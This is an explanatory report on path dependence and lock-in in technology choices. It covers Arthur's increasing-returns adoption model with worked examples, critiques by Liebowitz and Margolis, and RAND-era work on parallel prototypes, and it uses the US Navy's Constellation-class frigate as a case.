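# Path dependence in technology decisions: how linear development locks organisations into early choices

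## What path dependence and a linear development process are

Path dependence is a process in which early events set off self-reinforcing effects that narrow later choices. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a market can settle on one technology, not always the best one, and then stay with it. Organisation theorists later applied it to firms and public bodies, which often must choose a technology before they know much about it and then find the choice hard to reverse.

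A recent example is the US Navy's Constellation-class frigate, a small warship. The Navy took up contract options worth over $3.4 billion, covering six ships, before the basic design was complete. In November 2025, after several years of slow progress and uncertain costs, it announced that it would stop work on four of the six. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the other two were still under construction in June 2026, but the Navy was reviewing what capability, if any, they would provide (*Weapon Systems Acquisition*, 2026).

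### Path dependence in the strict sense

Whether the frigate is a case of path dependence depends on how strictly we define the term. Many writers use it to mean only that the past matters. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) counted more than eighty papers from 1995 to 2008 that referred to the concept in three leading management journals, and complained that most organisation research used it as a metaphor. The complaint seems fair. Every organisation's history affects its decisions to some degree, so under the loose definition everything is path dependent and the term explains nothing.

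In the strict sense, path dependence must also be caused by a self-reinforcing mechanism, in which each use of an option makes its next use more attractive. Economists mostly have in mind increasing returns, where an option's benefits grow as more people adopt it or as they use it more often. Sydow and colleagues allow for other sources of feedback inside organisations, such as biased perception, emotional reactions and power struggles.

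Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example of path dependence. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* traces the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the British engineer George Stephenson, who carried it over from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge. But a new line benefits from matching the lines it connects to, because trains can then run through, so every mile of standard track made the standard gauge more attractive to whoever built next. More than half of the world's railway routes now use the standard gauge.

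Lock-in occurs when an organisation or market keeps to one option even though a better one is available. Switching cost is the expense and effort of changing to another option, including retraining, redesign and testing. For a railway, this means new track and wheels, as well as getting neighbouring lines to convert at about the same time.

A high switching cost does not by itself show path dependence. In the simplest case, which Puffert calls trivial, a firm keeps obsolete equipment because it has already paid for it, and the effect ends when the equipment wears out. The standard railway gauge, by contrast, has outlived all of its original equipment, because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. Sydow and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that when an organisation's resources merely fit together well, switching may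 be difficult but does not become increasingly impossible. The test is therefore whether leaving gets harder each time the organisation uses the option again, or was about as hard on the day it signed the contract.

Lock-in is also looser inside an organisation than in a market, because a chief executive can order a division to stop, while nobody has the authority to make the world's railways change gauge. Sydow and colleagues therefore picture a locked-in organisation as moving along a corridor, with some room for variation but little chance of leaving.

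### Arthur's four properties

The economist W. Brian Arthur formalised the idea. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) starts with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep left, the greater the advantage of keeping left, and the same goes for the right, so eventually everyone drives on one side. A dog running into the road at a critical moment may determine which side. Arthur calls such things "historical small events" and defines them as events outside the observer's knowledge.

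He then modelled people choosing in turn between two technologies, A and B, and found that when the returns from both increase with use, the process can have four awkward properties. He defined each property by its opposite. Let *x*ₙ be A's share of the market after *n* people have chosen. The last column of the table gives the stage at which Sydow and colleagues place each property.

| Property | The process would lack it if... | When it holds |
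|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable outcome | an observer who knew everyone's preferences and payoffs could write down forecasts of *x*ₙ in advance whose error shrinks to zero with probability one | At the beginning; behaviour becomes more and more predictable as the path forms |
| Several possible outcomes (non-ergodicity) | any two runs of small events led, with probability one, to shares *x*ₙ and *x*′ₙ whose difference shrinks to zero | In the later stages, as history selects among outcomes that were all open at the start |
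| Inflexibility | an arbitrarily small change in one technology's returns, at any stage, could still alter how many people choose it later | In the later stages |
| Possible inefficiency | at no stage would the options people passed over have paid better than the ones they took | In the later stages; the first choices may well be efficient |

In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) wrote that this inflexibility means standard taxes or subsidies do not easily move the economy off its path.

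Arthur listed these as properties of the process in general. Sydow and colleagues objected that each belongs to a particular phase, and they divided the process into an open phase, a phase in which feedback narrows the options, and lock-in. This makes path dependence hard to diagnose in time to do something about it. Early on, the only sign is uncertainty, which every new project has. By the time the rigidity and waste are obvious, changing course is no longer cheap.

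The most disputed property of path dependence is inefficiency. Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example, built it into the concept because he wanted to explain how an inferior design could survive in a market. Arthur and others treat it as a separate question. Sydow and colleagues keep it in a weaker form, as potential inefficiency, arguing that an organisation unable to change will sooner or later meet circumstances that call for change. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) calls that later moment a "rationality shift". An organisation can therefore lose its flexibility years before the loss harms it.

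The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to this argument. In their view, staying put is efficient if moving to the better option would cost more than it brings. They accept that history can select the outcome, but doubt that anyone has found a case where people could have profitably fixed a bad outcome and failed to. Puffert replies that proponents of path dependence mostly have in mind cases of poor foresight, where nobody could have known which option would pay best. Both points can be true, because an organisation may be right not to switch today and still have had good reason, some years earlier, to keep a second option open.

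### Near neighbours

Organisations get stuck for many reasons unrelated to self-reinforcement. Schreyögg and Sydow (2011) compare several of them in *Organizational Path Dependence*, which has the same main title as the 2009 article.

- **Sunk cost** is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover; managers often hold on to a project for its sake, but since every investment has sunk costs, counting them as path dependence would bring back the truism that the past matters.
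- **Escalation of commitment** means putting more resources into a failing course of action, often to justify the first decision, and it differs from path dependence in that the course fails from the outset, where a path-dependent one usually begins with success.
- **Structural inertia** is the stiffness that organisations in general acquire by making their routines reliable, whereas path dependence affects only some of them.
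- **Imprinting** is the lasting mark of the conditions under which founders set up an organisation (the Paris Opera, founded in 1669, is a well-studied case), and here the pattern exists from the start, while nobody can see the shape of a path at its beginning.

Path dependence is hard to separate from escalation of commitment. Schreyögg and Sydow grant that growing commitment is itself a reinforcing process and can end in lock-in, but escalation starts with a failure and is driven by the wish to save face or avoid admitting a loss. The other distinctions are clearer. Sydow and colleagues (2020) say that path dependence is more the exception than the rule, and that its theorists do not expect most decisions or routines to become path dependent.

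By this standard, the frigate is a doubtful example of path dependence. The Navy had sunk money into it and stopping was expensive, but money spent on one hull does not make the next more attractive, and the Navy did eventually stop four ships. Learning in the shipyard, or a supply chain and crew training built around one class of ship, could have supplied the missing feedback in time, but there had been little chance for that because no ship had yet been delivered.

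### Linear, iterative and parallel development

In a linear development process, an organisation follows a fixed order of steps and makes the main choices at the start.

1. Planners forecast the need. They estimate what users will want when the product enters service, which for a major US weapon programme now means, by GAO's reckoning, more than twelve years ahead.
2. They turn the forecast into requirements, such as a ship's speed, range and weapons, and the sponsor fixes a budget and a schedule to go with them.
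3. Engineers design the product. For a ship, basic and functional design fixes the steel structure and the routes for electricity and water, and detail design then turns the computer model into work instructions for each block of the hull.
4. The contractor builds it.
5. Testers compare the finished article with the requirements.
6. The organisation integrates it with the other equipment, software and people it has to work with.

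Each step usually ends with a gate, a formal review at which managers approve the project for its next phase, change it or stop it. These reviews are unreliable if managers measure progress poorly. The Navy certified the frigate's basic and functional design as complete in August 2022 and began construction, but GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) judged the design incomplete by the standards of leading commercial shipbuilders.

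GAO describes the frigate's development as traditional and linear, which is right in that the Navy made its main commitments early. But the Navy also started building before it had finished designing, when it should have done these steps in sequence. The commercial shipbuilders GAO holds up as models finish the functional design before they start construction, because late design changes mean tearing out finished work. Unlike the Navy, they keep the requirements open until the design is complete. The fixed order is therefore not to blame for everything. Much of the criticism of linear development is aimed at step 2, where a sponsor sets requirements, money and dates before anyone understands the design.

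Iterative development repeats a cycle of design, testing and revision, during which requirements may change. The companies that GAO studied run three overlapping cycles: modelling and simulation, validation with prototypes, and production. They review a product's business case at least every six months and make their largest investments only after validating a design for a "minimum viable product", which has just enough capability for customers to see its value. They leave less urgent or less ready features for later versions. US defence policy still treats iterative development mainly as a way to write software.

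In parallel development an organisation pursues several designs at once and chooses among them after tests. This lets it learn about the alternatives before giving any of them up, but it also pays for work that it will discard. Real programmes mix the approaches. In February 2018 the Navy gave five industry teams sixteen-month contracts of nearly $15 million each to develop competing concepts for the frigate, based on ships already proven at sea. In April 2020 it gave one shipbuilder the contract for detailed design and construction. The competition kept the choice of ship open for a while, but it ended well before the Navy could learn how much work the winning design would need to meet the Navy's specifications.

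This report uses "linear anticipation", which is not a standard term, to describe a habit that often goes with linear development. An organisation forecasts a future need once, fixes the requirements on that forecast, and then develops to them in order. It could follow the six steps and still revisit its forecast at each gate, but many organisations do not, and their engineers then build to a twelve-year-old forecast.

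### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on early technology choices comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, histories of particular technologies, case studies of firms, comparisons of development projects, audits of public programmes and, more recently, reports on AI systems in use. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each. Among the papers that build on the 2009 article by Sydow and colleagues, historical case analysis is the most common method. Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, prefer simulations, experiments and the investigation of counterfactuals. They have a point, because a history records what followed from one starting point and cannot rerun events from another. But controlled methods also have a weakness. Arthur's model assumes self-reinforcement from the first move, so it can show what such feedback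 would do but not that any real organisation has it.

Two questions apply to every kind of evidence. The first is whether the choice was self-reinforcing, meaning that using the option made it more attractive to use again, or whether there was only a high cost of change. The second is whether the development process caused the lock-in or merely accompanied it. Cause can be hard to establish, as in Navy shipbuilding. GAO reports that earlier Navy programmes with a linear approach ran late, over budget or both. But warships are large, expensive and slow to build under any process, and without a comparable warship developed iteratively, it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the process and how much from the ship.

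## Models of how one technology comes to dominate a market

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall recognised that if several firms' costs fall as they grow, one of them will end up with the whole industry, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Supply and demand were consistent with several outcomes, and theory could not determine which would occur. Arthur addressed this by modelling the market one adopter at a time and treating the order of events as random. The idea took a while to catch on. His 1983 working paper went through 14 rewrites over six years before it became the 1989 article, according to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which published the first version.

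### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outmoded one, much as steam, electric and gasoline engines competed to power the first cars. Each adopter chooses between them when its old equipment wears out. Adopters cannot wait for the new technologies to improve, because they cannot do without a machine, and they never switch afterwards. No one owns A or B, so no one can cut prices to win customers. Adopters know exactly how much they would gain from each technology at the time they choose, and they take the better one.

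Type R adopters naturally prefer technology A, and type S adopters prefer technology B. Both types get increasing returns, because experience in use leads to better versions of each technology.

| Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Gives up its favourite when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | *aR* + *r* × *nA* | *bR* + *r* × *nB* | B leads by more than (*aR* − *bR*) / *r* |
| S | *aS* + *s* × *nA* | *bS* + *s* × *nB* | A leads by more than (*bS* − *aS*) / *s* |

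Here *nA* and *nB* are the numbers of past adopters, and *r* and *s* are what each past adopter adds to the payoff. The first term in each formula is the payoff to the first adopter, so *aR* is greater than *bR*, and *bS* is greater than *aS*.

The last column follows from the other two. An R adopter chooses B over A when *bR* + *r* × *nB* is greater than *aR* + *r* × *nA*. Rearranging gives the threshold, *nB* − *nA* > (*aR* − *bR*) / *r*. The choice therefore depends on B's lead in adopters, not on the size of the market.

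In the model, the order in which people adopt is random only because the observer doesn't know when each person's old machine will fail. The observer knows all the payoffs, but sees the next adopter as equally likely to be an R or an S.

### A worked example

Suppose R adopters get 10 + 0.1 × (past adopters of A) from A and 8 + 0.1 × (past adopters of B) from B. S adopters have the mirror image, with 8 for A and 10 for B. Each type prefers its favourite by 2 points, and each past adopter is worth 0.1, so each type gives up its favourite when the other technology leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20. (At exactly 20 the payoffs tie, and we can assume people stay with their favourite.)

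Until one technology leads by 21 adopters, everyone chooses their own favourite. A's lead rises by one when an R adopter arrives and falls by one when an S adopter arrives, like a running score of coin tosses. Once A's lead reaches 21, S adopters choose A as well, so every later arrival adds to the lead. At −21, R adopters choose B as well, and B's lead grows in the same way. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers, and it reaches one barrier or the other with probability one.

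Starting from equal adoption, a market takes an average of 441 adopters to lock in, with a standard deviation of about 360. To derive the average, let *T*(*d*) be the average number of further adopters before lock-in when A leads by *d*. Each new adopter raises or lowers the lead by one with equal chance, so *T*(*d*) = 1 + ½*T*(*d* + 1) + ½*T*(*d* − 1), with *T* equal to zero at 21 and −21. The solution is *T*(*d*) = 441 − *d*². The chance that A wins from a lead of *d* is (*d* + 21) / 42, so a lead of only 10 raises it from 50% to 74%.

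If lock-in comes at the 441st adopter with A ahead, A has 231 users and B has 210. Anyone who looked only at the market shares, 52% to 48%, would think the contest was still close, although the market had already locked in to A.

After that, every sale raises the cost of undoing the result. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would bring the next S adopter back to B. A hundred adopters later, the lead is 121 and the subsidy has to exceed 10.1. The example therefore meets the strict test for path dependence.

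The example is weaker evidence that accidents determine market outcomes than it first appears, because it assumes that the two types are equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a gambler's-ruin problem, gives a method for unequal arrivals. By this method, A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of arrivals are type R, and about 98.5% of the time if 55% are. Accidents of timing therefore mainly decide close contests, at least when feedback is this weak.

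### Constant and diminishing returns

The result depends on the sign of *r* and *s*. Setting both to 0 in the example, or to −0.1, changes it completely.

| Returns | A's lead over B | A's long-run share | Effect of a small, permanent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing (+0.1) | Wanders until it reaches 21 or −21, then grows for good | 0% or 100% | None after lock-in |
| Constant (0) | Wanders without limit | 50% | None |
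| Diminishing (−0.1) | Stays between −21 and 21 | 50% | Changes some later choices |

Under constant returns, R adopters always take A and S adopters always take B. One technology's lead can grow large, but the market grows much faster. After 10,000 adopters a typical lead is about 100, which gives one side 50.5%. Under diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. R adopters stop choosing A when it gets too far ahead, which reduces its lead. In both cases the order in which adopters arrive does not affect the final shares, and an observer can forecast them.

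Of Arthur's four properties, increasing returns can bring all of them, constant returns bring only inflexibility, and diminishing returns bring none. The returns must also keep increasing. Suppose each technology in the worked example stops improving after its 100th adopter. If neither has pulled 21 adopters ahead by the time both have passed 100, both types of adopter keep choosing their favourites for ever and the technologies share the market. Arthur noted this exception, which may matter a good deal because most learning curves flatten at some point.

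### The Pólya urn

A simpler model shows how an early accident can have lasting effects. An urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Each draw takes a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold three black balls and one white, two of each, or one black and three white. In the long run the share of black balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the first few draws largely determine where it settles.

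No colour takes over Pólya's urn, however, because the chance of drawing a colour equals its share of the balls. If 60% of the balls are black, the next draw is black 60% of the time, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews models in which the chance can be higher or lower than the share. If each new customer asks three past customers, picked at random, and buys what most of them bought, a product with share *x* wins a fraction 3*x*² − 2*x*³ of new sales. At a share of 60% it wins 64.8%, so its share grows, and eventually one product takes the whole market.

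Now suppose customers follow the majority of their sample of three with probability *p* and buy the other product otherwise. If *p* is below 5/6, the market drifts back to an even split, however far ahead one product starts. If *p* is 7/8, the market settles near 79% to 21%, and which product gets the larger share depends on chance early on. One option therefore dominates only if the positive feedback is strong, and even then the other may keep a fifth of the market.

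### The option that never gets started

Neither outcome in the worked example is obviously harmful, because A and B mirror each other and a large market is equally well off with either. In his 1989 article, Arthur used a table of payoffs for identical adopters to show how a market can settle on the worse option.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
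| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. Later adopters find that A has improved somewhat, while B is still at 4 because nobody has used it. After 100 adoptions, A's payoff is 20, whereas B's would have been 34 after the same number. The model has no randomness, so anyone with the payoff table could predict the result. A manager who compares two options once, on present performance, is in much the same position as the first adopter and misses how each would improve with use.

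Here too, correction becomes more expensive as more people adopt A. At the start, a subsidy of a little over 6 would persuade someone to try B, but after 100 adoptions of A it would take more than 16. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. He also recognised that governments often cannot tell which technology will pay best in the end, and that exploring many of them is expensive.

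### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) criticise writers on the subject for establishing a weak claim and then relying on a strong one. They separate path dependence into three degrees.

In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as in the mirror-image example above. In the second, the outcome turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that when the choice was made. In the third, people knew or could have found out that another path was better, and could feasibly have taken it, but did not. Such an error is called "remediable", a term taken from the economist Oliver Williamson.

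Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. They treat durable choices, and decisions that look bad in hindsight, as part of ordinary economics. In their view, a market fails when people pass up an available gain. This test is hard to meet because a critic has to name an arrangement that would have worked and show that its benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of getting every user to move together.

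By this test, the degree of path dependence in Arthur's payoff table depends on who could know the payoffs. If nobody could know that B would eventually yield 34, choosing A is a second-degree error. For a third-degree error, someone must have known about B's later payoffs and failed to profit from the knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis think this unlikely because it requires certain people to know B's merits and others to be ignorant of them.

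Their main argument is that a firm holding the patent on B can pay the first users to choose B and recover the money from later ones. By the steps of the table, the firm must make up a gap of 6 for each of the first ten adopters and 3 for each of the next ten, or 90 in total, plus a little to break ties. Over 100 adopters, B is worth 1,750 in total and A is worth 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but the steps of the table add up to 1,750.) The owner of A can offer subsidies too, but has less to spend. With fewer than 70 adopters, A is worth more in total, and its owner can afford to outbid B's.

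One example comes from land. Firms often do better when they cluster, so nobody wants to be the first to move to a new site. The landowner can charge the first few low rents, because rents will rise when the others come.

Liebowitz and Margolis's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998) adds that the payoff lines have to cross, so technology B must start worse and improve faster. If the gains come from compatibility with other users, it is hard to see why they should be larger for one technology than the other. This is a good point about standards, but it is weaker for gains from learning, since there may well be more left to learn about an immature technology.

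### What defenders answer

Foresight does not settle the matter as easily as Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. They observe that if everybody knows the table and expects many users, choosing B is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by switching alone. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, this is correct, but choosing A is also an equilibrium, because a lone user of B gets 4 while everyone on A gets 20. People who know the table can see which outcome they would all prefer, but they still don't know what everybody else will do. Arthur expected beliefs about the likely winner, "even if founded on very little", to become self-fulfilling in such cases.

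The ownership argument applies to fewer cases than its proponents imply, because nobody owns the left side of the road, or steam propulsion in general. Arthur considered giving early users a right to compensation from later ones and found that this only partly works. Rivals could get around a right to one narrowly defined variant, and a right to a whole technology would discourage others from exploring it.

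Even when a firm can set its own prices, the better technology can lose. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, modelled a firm that considers a new technology while competing on price with a rival. Adoption disrupts the firm's work at first, and the firm needs customers to learn the technology. The rival may capture those customers because it expects higher profits if the firm never learns. As a result, firms can pass up technologies that would make everyone better off, and they tend to favour ones that are worth less overall but pay off sooner. Total value therefore does not decide the bidding, as it does when Liebowitz and Margolis's two owners compete. However, firms in the model adopt more technologies when they face more competition.

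In a 1991 model by Robin Cowan, discussed by Liebowitz and Margolis, nobody knows at the start which of two technologies is better. With each trial, the technology being tried improves and people learn more about it, so the worse one can win because people tried it more. Liebowitz and Margolis class this as third-degree path dependence in principle, because a planner could have paid for more experiments. That seems to expect too much of the planner, who would have had to decide how many trials were enough without knowing what they would reveal.

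Arthur and his critics Liebowitz and Margolis disagree less about what the models prove than their tone suggests. Arthur wrote in 1983 that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy, and Liebowitz and Margolis call the theory "only a demonstration of possibility". A model can prove that sensible people, each choosing well at the time, can together end up with a worse technology. It can also identify the conditions for this, which include feedback that is strong enough and lasts long enough, payoffs that cross, and nobody with both the knowledge and the means to intervene. Neither the model nor further computer simulation can show how often real markets meet those conditions.

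### Two models from 2026

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models who collects the gains from an AI tool that doctors can adopt fully, use only for their own convenience, or reject. Its main example is software that transcribes consultations. The software saves a doctor time on notes, but the clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors reorganise their appointments and the booking system changes too.

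A doctor prefers full adoption to partial use when

*α* × *Φ* > (*c* − *cP*) + (*bP* − *bG*)

where *Φ* is the system-wide benefit, close to zero until adoption passes a threshold, and *α* is the share of it that the doctor receives. The right-hand side is the extra disruption of full adoption plus the private convenience the doctor gives up. To put made-up numbers on it, let the right-hand side be 4 and the full system-wide benefit 20. A doctor who receives 10% of the benefit gets 2, and will not change even if every colleague does. A doctor who receives 30% gets 6, so full adoption can sustain itself once it is common. It still cannot get started unaided, because the first doctors to change pay the 4 and get almost nothing back. The system therefore has two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them.

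According to the landowner argument, the hospital should pay the first doctors and recover the money later. In Ercole's model, the hospital can promise them a share of the gains, but the promise fails because they expect the hospital to break it once they have changed how they work. Ercole also assumes that disruption costs fall while adoption is above the threshold and never rise again, so even a failed attempt that passed the threshold makes the next one easier. This is a strong assumption, since a clinic that returned to its old appointment system might have to learn everything again.

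*Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (Kikuchi, 2026) applies a threshold model to the adoption of SWIFT gpi, a faster service for international payments, by 17 of the world's largest banks. In the model, adoption spreads slowly between connected institutions until it reaches a critical mass, and then it cascades. Better-connected banks adopted earlier (a correlation of −0.69 between adoption time and the model's measure of influence), and banks that moved before the threshold scored 11.81 on that measure, against 7.83 for later adopters. This fits the theory, but the sample is small, and well-connected banks might have gone first without any threshold because they had the most to gain. All 17 banks were moving to the new service, so the data cannot show how often such groups fail to switch.

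In this model, a temporary push has permanent effects only if it carries adoption past the critical mass. Kikuchi cites a study by Crouzet and colleagues (2023) of India's sudden withdrawal of banknotes, which caused a temporary shortage of cash and a lasting rise in the use of digital wallets. Crouzet and colleagues attributed 45% of the response to adoption by users and adoption by merchants reinforcing each other.

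## Models of why a linear process commits an organisation early

In Arthur's model, adopters choose between technologies that already exist. An organisation that develops its own equipment has to choose earlier, between designs on paper, and may wait years to find out whether it chose well. Critics of linear anticipation argue that it makes organisations commit before they have learned much.

1. A forecast fixes the requirements, along with a budget and a delivery date.
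2. The requirements rule out designs. A required speed or weight excludes every design that would miss it, including some that nobody has examined closely.
3. Suppliers, tools and training gather round the design that remains. Each contract, special machine and training course makes it more expensive to leave.
4. The tests that could reveal a mistake come last, when change already costs a great deal.

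A linear process can lock an organisation into a mistake even if nobody makes a foolish decision, because commitments build up before the information needed to judge them is available. This argument is weaker if changes stay easy to make, or if no early test could have revealed the mistake.

### A choice between two designs

Suppose an organisation has two designs for a machine, A and B. Each is equally likely to cost 60 or 120 to complete, and the two costs are independent. If the organisation commits to A, its expected cost is 90.

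Now suppose the organisation prototypes and tests B as well as A, for an extra 10, and then completes the cheaper design. Both designs turn out expensive only a quarter of the time, so the cheaper one costs ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 120 = 75 on average. The extra prototype brings the total to 85, a saving of 5. The prototype would be worth building at any price below 15.

In a linear process, the organisation skips B's prototype and learns A's cost late. If that cost is 120, changing to B, which it expects to cost 90, is worthwhile only if switching costs less than 30. By then the organisation will already have spent part of the 120, which lowers this limit. If it has spent 20, finishing A takes another 100, so changing is worthwhile only if switching costs less than 10. Once it has spent 30, it has no reason to change even if switching is free. The organisation can therefore be right to stay at every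 step and still end up with the expensive outcome half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it had tested both designs.

Early commitment does little harm if switching later is cheap. If the organisation learns A's cost before spending much on it, and can switch for an amount *S* below 30, it pays ½ × 60 + ½ × (90 + *S*) = 75 + *S*/2 on average. This is less than 85 when *S* is below 20, so in that case the organisation does better without the second prototype.

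The value of the extra prototype also depends on how much the possible costs differ. If each design costs either 80 or 100, the extra prototype is worth only 5. If both designs rely on the same unproven engine, they will probably be cheap or expensive together, so the second helps less. When the correlation between their costs is one third, the extra prototype is worth the 10 it costs.

Step 3 determines whether the organisation's position is path dependent in the strict sense. Money already spent on A keeps the organisation on A only until the machine wears out, a case Puffert calls trivial. Tools, trained staff and supplier relationships can last longer. If they also make A's successor cheaper to build than B's, each generation strengthens the case for the next, and this feedback makes the position strictly path dependent.

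### Klein and Meckling on development as learning

The idea that developers should keep such choices open goes back to economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, Klein and Meckling (1958) argued that developers should start on a course consistent with many end products and narrow the choice as the work proceeds, rather than begin by choosing among specific products. *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects* (2012) revisited the article and judged its ideas relevant to today's projects.

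RAND's evidence came mostly from Air Force programmes. Klein, Meckling and Mesthene (1958), in *Military Research and Development Policies*, reviewed the histories of many postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines, and all of the bombing and navigation systems. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, contrasted developing a fighter with building a bridge, where engineers know at the outset roughly what a design will cost and how it will perform. Fighter developers find this out as they go. Of six fighters Klein examined, four ended up with different engines from those planned and three in quite different roles.

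But early commitment can still be reasonable under uncertainty. Suppose a system will cost $100 million to develop, and the first estimates won't improve until the whole sum is spent. The developer may as well pick the option with the lower expected cost. If $15 or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, however, it makes sense to start on several options and drop the bad ones. Klein compared this to eliminating suspects in a crime.

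The argument therefore depends on how soon developers learn. In Klein's sample of 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programmes, the errors shrank fairly steadily as development went on, except in one programme where the estimates at first got worse. Preliminary cost figures for 22 aircraft and missile systems showed a similar pattern. The early stages are also cheap. Halfway through its schedule, a programme had typically spent well under half its money. A developer could test a preliminary model of a jet engine for perhaps $5 to $15 million, whereas serious problems could still turn up after it had spent $150 million.

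These samples are small. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, the economist F. M. Scherer also pointed out that some uncertainties last longer than others. He judged from Harvard's data on weapon programmes that doubts about technical feasibility and performance fall sharply early on, estimates of time and cost improve steadily, and reliability, running costs and military usefulness stay uncertain until late. If so, an early prototype protects an organisation against a design that cannot work, but much less against one that works but keeps breaking down, or that nobody needs by the time it is ready.

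Klein also objected to fixing requirements exactly. Someone who needs an engine today should pick the existing one whose balance of thrust and fuel economy suits the aircraft. But Klein argued that a developer who insists on an exact balance in a new engine will end up with a worse engine than a developer who accepts whatever combination the work produces, because tight limits on each part make every part harder to develop. Klein admitted lacking the evidence to convince a sceptic. The best support was that winning engines usually beat the losers in all important respects and ended up in many kinds of aircraft, regardless of which one their makers first had in mind.

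### Nelson on parallel designs

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a model to work out how many designs a sponsor should develop in parallel. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example from Nelson's 1961 version, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the design turns out to be good and takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. With probability 0.6, it turns out to be poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one, and otherwise a poor one.

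With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. A second prototype raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64% and lowers the expected cost to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The fighter also arrives about seven months sooner.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. The Air Force could test one and start the next only if that one proved poor, up to a total of three. The last two columns of the table add a charge for each month until the fighter is ready.

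| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Months | Total at $1 million a month | Total at $0.25 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 | 104.5 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 100.7 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 102.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 | 96.8 |

Nelson assumed that a month was worth $1 million, which makes building three prototypes at once the best plan. If a month is worth a quarter of that, building them one after another is best. Committing to a single prototype is the worst plan in both cases.

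Scherer's own models combine the two approaches. In one, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 attempts in the first period and then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and the sponsor stops as soon as one succeeds. The large batches come late because the sponsor may never have to pay for them. Scherer also found that the best number of attempts rises as success becomes more valuable and as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

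Nelson's memorandum recommends parallel work most strongly when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Chemical compounds are much cheaper to make than aircraft, which may be why DuPont could make 81 of them in 1934, during the search that led to nylon, and then continue work on five.

### When to plan, learn or run trials in parallel

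Nelson's Air Force knows everything that could happen and how likely it is. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, asked what a project team should do when it does not. In their model, a project's payoff Π depends on the state of the world, ω, and on the team's actions, *A*. The team cannot tell every state apart, so it groups them into events, and it works from a simplified model of what its actions will do. Its information is adequate if it meets two conditions:

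- Any two states that the team puts in the same event give the same payoff whatever the team does, so that Π(ω₁, *A*) = Π(ω₂, *A*) for every *A*.
- The team's model never rules out something that can in fact happen.

One case is Ladera Ranch, a site in southern California where a company was moving earth to prepare land for houses. The company knew that the soil might be wet or dry and could plan for both. But if it never considered that prehistoric ruins might lie under the site, its information was inadequate, because it would treat dry soil with ruins as the same event as dry soil without them, although the payoffs are very different.

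A team can have adequate information without being certain what will happen. If it knows what might go wrong, it can write a contingency plan for each possibility, and Pich and colleagues consider such planning sufficient even for very large projects. A linear process suits a project like their example, a cruise ship under construction in St Nazaire, where hundreds of subcontractors work at once on a well-understood design.

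When something unforeseen happens, the team has to learn, which means revising its understanding of the project and perhaps changing the goal as well as the plan. The Ladera team did this when it found ruins or a rare species. Pich and colleagues add that a team needs the authority to do this from the start, along with flexible contracts and sponsors who do not judge it only by the original targets.

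Sometimes so many factors interact that the team cannot work out which plan is best. It can then run several trials and keep the best result, an approach Pich and colleagues call selectionism. NASA did this with the lunar module in the 1960s, and car makers often build complete prototypes of several concepts.

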